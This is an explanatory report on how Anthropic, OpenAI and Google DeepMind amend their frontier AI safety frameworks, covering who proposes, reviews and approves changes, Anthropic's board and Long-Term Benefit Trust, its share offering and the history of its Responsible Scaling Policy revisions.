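# Who approves changes to AI companies' safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

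## What safety frameworks are and who can change them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out the severe risks it tests its models for, the safeguards it will apply if a model proves dangerous, and who makes those decisions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

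Most frameworks are based on a company's promise to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. This condition is called a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or further analysis become necessary.

Biological weapons are the usual example. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests that cover the process of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Staff report the results, and an internal group judges whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must secure the model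 against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders can use it. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring and banning users, or limiting access to trusted customers. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

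Anthropic sets its first threshold at nearly the same level, significant help to people with something like an undergraduate science degree. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the company plans to respond with programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, rewards for people who find ways around those programs, and security controls.

The wording of such clauses can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose OpenAI moved its baseline from the tools of 2021 to the tools of 2026. Today's novices already have capable AI models, so a new model would add less to what they could do. The same model might then fall below a threshold that it would have crossed under the old text.

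### Why the amendment rule matters

An amendment is any change to a framework's text, from a corrected typo to a full rewrite. The amendment rule is the clause specifying who proposes, reviews and approves amendments. METR found some provision for updates in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight.

A safety framework requires little of a company when it is published. Later, when a model crosses a threshold, the company has to hold back a product or spend months on security while its competitors sell theirs. That is also when it has the most to gain from changing the framework. If the managers under that pressure can rewrite the framework alone, a promise not to release a model without safeguards comes close to meaning that the company won't do so unless it changes its mind.

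Such a promise still has some force. Employees, journalists and regulators can compare the old text with the new, and a company that drops a safeguard may damage its reputation. Anthropic relies on similar pressure for its public list of safety goals, which it hopes will advance work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". But the embarrassment comes after the change, and a company may decide to accept it. A separate body with the power to refuse could stop the change beforehand. How much protection that adds depends on how far the body's information and incentives differ from the managers'. A board that hears only the chief executive's account, and stands to gain as much from the launch, will probably reach the same conclusion as the chief executive.

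A company can also shed a commitment through gradual loosening, without ever repealing it. Each amendment relaxes the text a little, and the relaxed text becomes the baseline for judging the next amendment. If a safeguard's strength could be measured and each amendment removed a tenth of what remained, reviewers would see a 10% cut each time. After five amendments, 59% of the original strength would be left, though perhaps nobody would have agreed to a 41% cut at once. Real safeguards have no such scale, which makes the drift harder to see, and there may be a good reason for each step.

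The hope is that an outside approver slows this drift, because staff have to justify each step to someone with no launch date to meet. Staff may also never propose a step they expect to be refused, though this would leave no public trace and so is hard to confirm or rule out. But an approver who looks only at changes from the latest version is as prone to drift as anyone else. To catch it, the approver has to compare the proposal with a version several amendments back. This argument is based on incentives, and there is little record to test it against because the oldest framework dates from September 2023.

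Anthropic's one written safeguard against loosening covers its safety goals rather than the RSP itself. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making those goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This commitment concerns Anthropic's motives for changing a goal, which Anthropic itself judges.

### Grades of involvement

Companies give other bodies very different roles in changing a safety framework, and readers can easily miss the verbs in an amendment rule that define those roles. The roles relevant here fall into six grades, ordered roughly from weak to strong.

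- Notification means that a body learns of a decision after someone else has made it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the RSP, normally approve the company's periodic Risk Reports and then share them with the board.
- Presentation for oversight means showing a body a change so that it can review it, without needing its consent. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that OpenAI wrote to meet new legal requirements, a committee of directors sees material updates in this way.
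- Consultation is a duty to ask for a view, with no duty to follow it. Anthropic must consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without equity in the company, on changes to the RSP.
- Recommendation means that a body studies a proposal and gives a formal opinion, which the decision-maker may reject. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does this for changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides.
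- Approval is consent without which a change cannot take effect. Anthropic's board holds this power over the RSP.
- Reversal is the power to undo a decision that someone else has already taken. OpenAI's board "may reverse a decision" of the company's leadership under the Preparedness Framework.

Recommending a change is similar to being consulted on it, since someone else makes the decision in both cases. A recommending body usually sees the proposal earlier and has to take a position, which makes it more awkward to ignore. OpenAI says explicitly that its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster".

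Whether a power to reverse changes is stronger than a power to approve them is debatable. If a board does nothing, a change that needs its approval does not take effect, but a change it can only reverse stays in force. To reverse a change, the directors have to notice it, disagree with it and overrule a chief executive who has already acted, which is much harder than withholding approval.

A body's grade can also vary with the subject. Anthropic only has to consult the Trust about changes to the RSP, but it needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports. It needs approval from both the Trust and the board for any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers. OpenAI (2025) stated before that year's AI summit in Paris that its board committee can delay a model's release until safety concerns are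 resolved, which is a much stronger power than the right to look at an amendment. A body's influence over the text of a framework therefore can't be inferred from its influence over launches, or vice versa.

### Boards, committees and councils

A grade is worth more or less depending on who holds it, and to whom they answer.

A board of directors has final authority over a company and can dismiss its chief executive. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out or, for serious breaches of duty, sue them. The chief executive often sits on the board too, so the board is only partly independent of management.

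A board committee is a small group of directors who handle one subject for the full board, such as audit or pay, and answer to it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and state attorneys general supervise it instead.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects, which gives them room to put safety ahead of earnings. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations. Under the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so a member of the public who thinks a board has severely weakened its safety framework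 cannot sue on that ground.

A management council is a group of executives and specialists that is appointed by management and answers to it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one example. The company's leadership picks its members and chair, and the members serve one-year terms. Another is Google DeepMind's Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Safety Council, which is led by the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg and makes recommendations on safety measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google (2026) also lists a Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council, a hybrid body of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Directors who sit on the AGI Futures Council may hear of a risk early, but discussing it there does not amount to a vote by Alphabet's board.

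Management councils can be useful because specialists catch mistakes that directors would miss, but when such a council approves an amendment, management is still approving its own amendment.

### The case for easy amendment

The main argument for keeping frameworks easy to change is that the science they rely on is young. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called the research behind Google DeepMind's first version "nascent and progressing quickly". Two years later, Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it still expected the framework to "evolve substantially".

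Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Its first framework relied on tests fixed in advance. The company dropped that approach in 2024 because such tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It later stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need because it found such lists "overly rigid". Its threshold for AI that automates AI research has been even harder to define, and Anthropic reworded it in April and July 2026. If each rewording had needed a year of outside review, staff would have spent that year judging models by a definition they already thought was wrong.

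In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it needed an approach going beyond its current Preparedness Framework. Most of that framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 version had anticipated an update before any model reached the Critical threshold, but the rewrite was still under way in August. In the meantime, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Both camps can cite this episode. The framework was out of date and needed a quick update, but the update came due just as a threshold was starting to delay the company's work and cost it money, which is when an outside approver would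 matter most.

A rule that slows changes to a safety framework delays improvements as well as loosening. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 added a tier of lower warning levels and raised the security standard for misuse risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the new version better than the previous one. People who worry about loosening would not want to delay changes like these.

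One could require outside consent only for changes that weaken a framework, or only for material ones, but then someone has to decide which changes those are. Another option is to keep the text general and leave the tests and controls to staff, as Anthropic has increasingly done, but staff can then alter a test without any amendment, and the approver has less to approve. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards without an amendment if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model that lacks comparable protection. The company must first confirm that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the competitor.

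The fast pace of the science seems to be a reason to avoid slow approval more than outside approval, and outside approval need not be slow. Anthropic amended the RSP four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026 under a rule that requires the board's consent. The board may have reviewed the amendments quickly and carefully, or it may have signed whatever it received, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

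The table lists the main bodies at each company by grade of involvement. Google's entries cover safety measures and model releases, not the wording of its framework.

| Company | Body | Grade of involvement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board of directors | Approval | Changes to the RSP |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Consultation | Changes to the RSP |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommendation | Changes to the Preparedness Framework |
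| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Approval | Changes to the Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI | Board of directors | Reversal | Leadership decisions under the Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Presentation for oversight | Material updates to the Frontier Governance Framework |
| Google | AGI Safety Council | Recommendation | Safety measures |
| Google | Launch Review forum | Approval | Model releases |

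## Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (8 July 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the date it takes effect and list the differences from the previous version in a changelog.

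The rule sets no period for the trustees to study a proposal and does not require them to put their advice in writing. The board does not have to answer that advice or publish it. The rule also requires no notice period, so outsiders may first see an amendment on the day it takes effect.

### How the rule has changed

The division of roles has stayed much the same since 2023. When Anthropic announced version 1.0 that September, it said that the board had approved the policy and would have to approve changes "following consultations with" the Trust. Taken literally, "following" means that the trustees advise before the board votes, while the later phrase "in consultation with" leaves the order open. This may be only a drafting choice, since a careful board would hear the trustees first under either wording. By version 2.1, of March 2025, the policy also specified that the chief executive and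 the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes.

The publication requirement has loosened slightly. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to update the public text "before any changes take effect", while version 3.4 also allows publication on the day they take effect. This makes little difference to outsiders, because Anthropic could have met the old requirement by publishing an hour ahead.

A footnote to the rule about competitors in version 2.1 also said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without comparable safeguards. The reason given was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The footnote's position suggests that Anthropic considered this a policy change needing the board's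 consent. OpenAI can make a similar adjustment without amending its framework.

The board controls the RSP's wording, but some changes in what the policy requires never reach it because management interprets unclear passages. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Under version 2.1, if the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company followed that officer's or the chief executive's interpretation and aimed to clarify the wording in the next update.

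Anthropic's safety framework contains the rule for amending it, so the board could remove the Trust from that rule through an ordinary amendment, as long as it consulted the trustees first. The Trust's power to elect directors is harder to remove because it is in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a Delaware company files with the state.

### How the board is filled

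*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, counts seven board seats under the certificate as it stood in early October 2026. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust elects the other four directors. It had filled three of those seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

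If the directors split evenly, the chief executive breaks the tie, unless he has a conflict of interest in the vote. On most boards, a tied motion fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can propose an amendment, vote for it as a director and then break a tie over it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, is consistent with this count as far as the Trust is concerned. It describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members". Authorised seats can be empty, so the Trust can have the right to a majority even when its directors are not a majority of the sitting board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published the day after the filing, Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company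 Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, make up a safety and risk committee. The report mentions no successor to Kreps.

Both members of that committee are Trust appointees, which could matter if the committee reviews amendments before the full board votes. Under the RSP, though, the full board approves amendments.

### The Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted the Trust. Directors who answer only to stockholders have strong reasons to put stockholders' finances first. If AI causes a disaster, many of the people it harms will have no contract with Anthropic and no vote. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could already legally weigh those people's interests, but its directors were not accountable to anyone for doing so. The Trust is meant to provide that accountability. Its trustees hold a special Class T stock, which has no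 economic value but lets them elect and remove some of the directors. They must use these powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected new members since then. Trustees serve one-year terms and hold no equity in the company. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called choosing five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

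The ban on equity does not remove every incentive. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee during all five amendments made that year. His move shows that a trustee can go straight into senior management, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his advice.

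Two new trustees joined in the second half of 2026. On 9 July, one day after version 3.4 came out, Anthropic (2026) announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. The other trustees were the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, which left one seat open.

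The trustees work under a trust agreement that Anthropic had kept private. Four days before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. There was also a private voting agreement, and loops inferred that the Trust is a party to it. The agreement might restrict whom the trustees can appoint to the board.

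### How stockholders could change or end the Trust

Anthropic has described three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees can agree a change with the board or with the other stockholders. Under a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this by saying that the Trust is an experiment. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains board seats, because Anthropic expected that it would have more experience by then and that the stakes would be higher. Anthropic did not give the percentages when it described the arrangement.

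*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly criticizes the failsafe. It argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic has not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. The trustees would have to keep a few large investors content if those investors could reach the threshold together, but the failsafe would hardly matter if it took nearly every stockholder. Outsiders couldn't tell which was closer to the truth without knowing the required percentages.

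In the certificate of incorporation, loops found nothing that lets stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary stock requires the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes of stock. Any provision for overriding the Trust would therefore have to be in the private trust agreement, which an outsider reading the certificate cannot check.

The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, such as a transfer of most of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable model. This right doesn't include a veto, so the trustees would have to act through their directors to stop such an action.

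### Who was in office at each amendment

The dates give only limited support to a common defence of the arrangement, which is that the Trust has more than a consultative role in RSP changes because a board it controls has to approve them. The first row of the table shows the original policy, and the other rows show its amendments.

| Version | Date | Directors elected by the Trust | Other directors | Trustees |
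|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | None | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Muehlhauser, Razavi | Bahl, Christiano, Matheny, Robinson, Shah |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kreps | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi | Bahl, Robinson, Shah |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Kreps | Same three | Bahl, Robinson, Shah |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Kreps | Same three | Bahl, Robinson, Shah |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell | Same three | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah |
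| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell | Same three | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | Same three | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah |
| 3.3 | Between 29 April and 8 July 2026 | The same four until Kreps left in May, then three | Same three | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan | Same three | Cuéllar, Fontaine, Shah |

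Directors elected by the Trust first held a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. They lost it in May, when Kreps left. Version 3.2 dates from those weeks, and version 3.3 may too. When the board approved the February 2026 rewrite, the Trust's directors held three of the six filled seats. If the chief executive's tie-break already applied then, they would have needed the support of one of the other three directors to block the rewrite.

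The Trust also had only three of its five trustees at the time of each amendment. This left fewer people to study each proposal, and one departure would have removed a third of them, though a smaller group can still give good advice.

The Trust could have elected more directors sooner. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an essay by lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes the original schedule. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic promised to complete this schedule within four years, by 2027. In 2024, critics were already counting three of the five seats as the Trust's to fill, but it had filled only one.

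An Anthropic employee responded to such criticism by saying that the appointments had no due date and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. The Trust stayed within the four years, and a good candidate may need time to sell shares in a competitor or leave another post. But the wait for a majority lasted well over a year, and the board approved all three amendments of 2024 and 2025 when the Trust had elected one of its four directors.

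### What the share offering changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The new owners have little say over who runs the company. The filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

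Class A, the stock on sale, carries one vote per share. Class N, held mainly by business partners, has almost no votes, and employees' Class E stock carries votes only on limited matters. The Trust keeps its Class T stock. The largest change is a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. Under Anthropic's filing, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not elect.

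Selling more Class A stock will not dilute this majority, according to a reading of the filing in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The founders vote as a group. If most of them cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

The founders have gained influence over the board at the expense of outside investors. Before the offering, preferred stockholders had their own seat. Stokel-Walker noted that the founders' votes now decide all three seats the Trust does not control. The Trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three, but if one of the Trust's seats is empty, the board could split three to three. Dario Amodei would then decide, if the tie-break survived into the new certificate.

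Under this structure, public investors cannot elect directors to drop an RSP safeguard they find too expensive or to tighten an RSP they think is too weak. That power stays with the founders and the Trust, so the founders' views on AI risk matter more than they would in an ordinary listed company, as does the Trust's willingness to disagree with them.

The new votes may also affect the failsafe. If the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors, who hold only 49.9% of the votes, could not abolish the Trust without the founders' support. The founders would already have more than half the votes they could count towards abolishing it, and with a hypothetical threshold of 75%, they would need about half of the remaining votes. Other conditions may make this harder, since according to Stokel-Walker any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

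KSL reported that once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the directors will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Anyone trying to take over the board would then need at least two elections to replace most of the directors. In the meantime, because the Trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some independence rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on the nominations and corporate governance committee, which normally looks for directors. She cannot use that position to veto the Trust's choices.

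### How much the Trust can influence an amendment

On paper, the trustees can only advise on an amendment. Popular AI reports that the securities filing expressly denies the Trust authority over daily management or strategy. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said after the OpenAI board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 that directors chosen by the Trust also owe duties to stockholders. According to the *Time* magazine article that reported his remarks, those directors would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

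That conclusion seems too strong. All directors have the same legal duties, but some have more to gain than others from a higher share price, and a director who depends on the trustees for a seat has a reason to listen to them. A public benefit corporation also gives its directors more room to accept a financial loss. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is supposed to let directors refuse such an offer.

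The trustees can go beyond advice and put pressure on the board in several ways. They could tell their directors why they object to a draft and ask them to vote against it. They could fill the empty seat before a close vote, which would give their side a four-to-three majority. They could also remove a director who kept ignoring them. Removal would be a drastic response to a single clause, and the trustees could hardly use it often, so the threat of it may matter more, especially if management expects to need the board's consent many times.

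All of these depend on the trustees seeing a draft early enough and understanding what it would change. A loosened definition can look like a technical correction. Since version 3.2 of the RSP, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly. This should help them follow the subject, but the briefings cover Risk Reports, not proposed amendments. The Trust can therefore probably shape the RSP's general direction, by choosing directors over several years, more easily than it can stop a particular change.

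People who know the company disagree about how much of this power the trustees use. Some critics believe that Anthropic's leaders have a large informal say in whom the Trust appoints, and point out that the directors it has chosen come from business and government rather than AI safety research. Defenders answer that formal control over a majority of board seats constrains management, and that a body meant as a backstop should rarely need to act. The trustees' quiet record is consistent with both views, because they may have had nothing to object to or may have deferred to management.

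The trustees' own account would help settle this, but little of it is public. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic described the Trust's work as choosing directors and advising the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of AI. The web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) contains no statement from the trustees about the RSP.

Critics have suggested ways to make the Trust more independent in practice. It could hire staff whom Anthropic cannot dismiss or have at least one full-time trustee. A named member of Anthropic's alignment team, which studies how to make models behave as intended, could also report directly to the trustees. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and Stubbs is a professor, so without such help they may have to rely on the managers who propose an amendment to explain what it does.

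## Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic amended the RSP three times before the rewrite of February 2026. Version 2.0 (15 October 2024) replaced most of the original text. Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) reworked the capability thresholds, and version 2.2 (14 May 2025) changed a footnote on security.

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. In 2023 the company placed its own models at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Each level required security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make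 up a trained model) and deployment measures against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose measures were not ready.

Anthropic announced in 2023 that its board had formally approved version 1.0, but it disclosed less about the next three versions. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the post that introduced version 2.0, names the co-founder Jared Kaplan as the new Responsible Scaling Officer and thanks outside groups for their feedback, but does not mention the board or the Trust. The notes on Anthropic's public page of RSP updates do not mention either body's part in versions 2.0, 2.1 or 2.2. The amendment rule required the board's consent and consultation with the Trust each time, so both presumably happened. But the announcement and the notes do not show when the board voted, what the trustees advised or whether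 anyone asked for changes.

### Version 2.0 and the board's approval of tests

In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped its fixed tests for dangerous abilities. One reason it gave in the changelog was that its best tests changed too often for it to be practical "to have our Board of Directors pre-approve evaluations".

Version 1.0 indirectly gave the board the power to approve changes to the tests, by making them part of the policy. In an appendix, Anthropic described five tasks for measuring whether a model could act on its own, including writing a simple computer worm and adding a feature to a piece of web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and a model that passed half the tasks had reached the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy. Any update to the document needed the board's approval. Anthropic gave "slightly modifying the set of evaluations" as an example of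 an update it expected to make, which suggests that adding a test counted as an update.

Another clause applied when a model triggered a test before the next level's safeguards were ready. Staff had to pause training and assess how dangerous the model was. If they decided the test had been too cautious, they could write a new one, but Anthropic had to amend the policy "before continuing training". The board's approval would have mattered most in this situation, because staff would have had an expensive training run on hold and needed the directors to agree that the test had been too cautious before resuming it.

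Version 2.0 removed both requirements. Staff now had to write a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below each threshold, and they could choose the tests they thought best. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination". If they decided to go ahead, they first shared the decision and the report with the board and the Trust. The board still approved the wording of the thresholds, but on testing it was now notified rather than asked for approval. Directors who disagreed with a report could still step in, but otherwise the decision stood.

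Anthropic's reason is plausible. Few directors can judge whether one biology test is better than another, and a test can go out of date within months. But the company cited only how often its tests changed, and gave no example of the board delaying a change. The argument also doesn't cover cases where a model has already triggered a test and staff want to replace it. Such cases should be rare, so Anthropic could have kept requiring board approval for them with little added burden. For routine changes, the board could have approved a general method and let staff choose tests within it.

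Before the amendment, staff had already changed some tests without amending the policy. Reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tasks in its latest round of testing, although the old policy could be read as requiring an update first. It called the policy ambiguous on this point and said the new tests were stronger. Version 1.0 gives some support to the claim of ambiguity, because it described the five tasks as placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially", which suggests that staff could replace them freely.

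*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, at first rejected this explanation and accused the company of misdescribing the ASL-3 threshold as a mere warning line. The author withdrew the criticism after a commenter concluded from the wording that the threshold referred to a whole class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and that the five were examples. If people who study these policies closely can disagree about whether a change of tests counts as an amendment, staff can also skip the board's approval in good faith.

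The commenter still thought the five tasks made a poor warning system. If they were a random sample of the class, a model that could do 60% of such tasks would pass fewer than three of the five about a third of the time, and so appear below the 50% line. Whoever picks the tests can therefore influence whether a model crosses a threshold, even if the threshold's wording never changes.

Anthropic admitted three other shortfalls from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In one subject area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. In the announcement, Anthropic said it had learned that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies"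 and that it had to track compliance better. For three of the four shortfalls, including the replaced tasks, version 2.0 changed the text in a way that accommodated what staff had done. The exception was the missing techniques, which Anthropic said it would now track. A board has reason to look closely at a proposal to relax a rule the company has just broken, even if the rule was a bad one, as some of these may well have been. There is no public sign of how closely the directors looked at these changes.

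The table sets out some of the other changes, with the reasons that Anthropic gave in the changelog.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that can act on their own | Passing half of the autonomy tasks triggers ASL-3 | Similar abilities lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards | Abilities at this level do not call for ASL-3 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | No threshold, only early ideas for ASL-4 | A new threshold | Progress could outpace the company's ability to respond |
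| Longest interval between full tests | Three months | Six months | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing |
| Safety margin | A sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as computing power | Informal forecasts of how abilities will grow | The science cannot yet support a precise figure |
| ASL-3 safeguards | A list of specific measures | General standards that staff must show they have met | Staff can adapt the measures as they learn more |

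In the changelog, Anthropic described only "the most notable" changes and did not spell out two others. One concerned when it could loosen the whole policy. In version 1.0, Anthropic could imagine loosening it substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult government authorities and, as far as possible, make its case in public. In a footnote on measuring risk, it also said that other companies' dangerous models could not make its own acceptable. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the emergency clause with the footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor posed a serious risk to the world. This condition was much easier to meet than imminent catastrophe, and it partly reversed the company's earlier view of what a rival's conduct could justify.

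Version 2.0 also reduced reporting to the Trust. Under version 1.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Trust every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies. Version 2.0 required the officer to update only the board on breaches of the policy. The trustees still received the reports on models and safeguards, but they no longer received regular reports on which rules the company was failing to follow. That information would have helped them judge proposals to change those rules.

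Outside reaction to version 2.0 focused on how vague it was. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, argued that Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with descriptions. He thought this would let the company relax its standards as its models improved, and that it amounted to asking the public to "trust us to handle it appropriately". The post's author agreed that the policy had become vaguer, but pointed out that the old one had contained few precise thresholds. The author also came to accept that promising specific safeguards far in advance would waste resources, because nobody yet knew which ones would work best.

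The less specific the text is, the more depends on who applies it. The post described the procedure for these decisions as little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding, and it called for strong outside audits. An Anthropic employee replied that no outside organisation could yet carry out such an audit. A METR employee disagreed, saying that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. Version 2.0 did require an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer would check only whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

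### Version 2.1 and the next safety level

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. The ASL-4 definition had to include tests that would give early warning of ASL-4 abilities. Anthropic would thus write the rules for each new level before it had a model that those rules would restrict.

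Version 2.0 had already weakened this promise. In it, Anthropic committed to adding the ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and checking any ASL-3 model against them before deploying it. This moved the deadline from the start of ASL-3 training to deployment, which may come months later, when a company has more money at stake.

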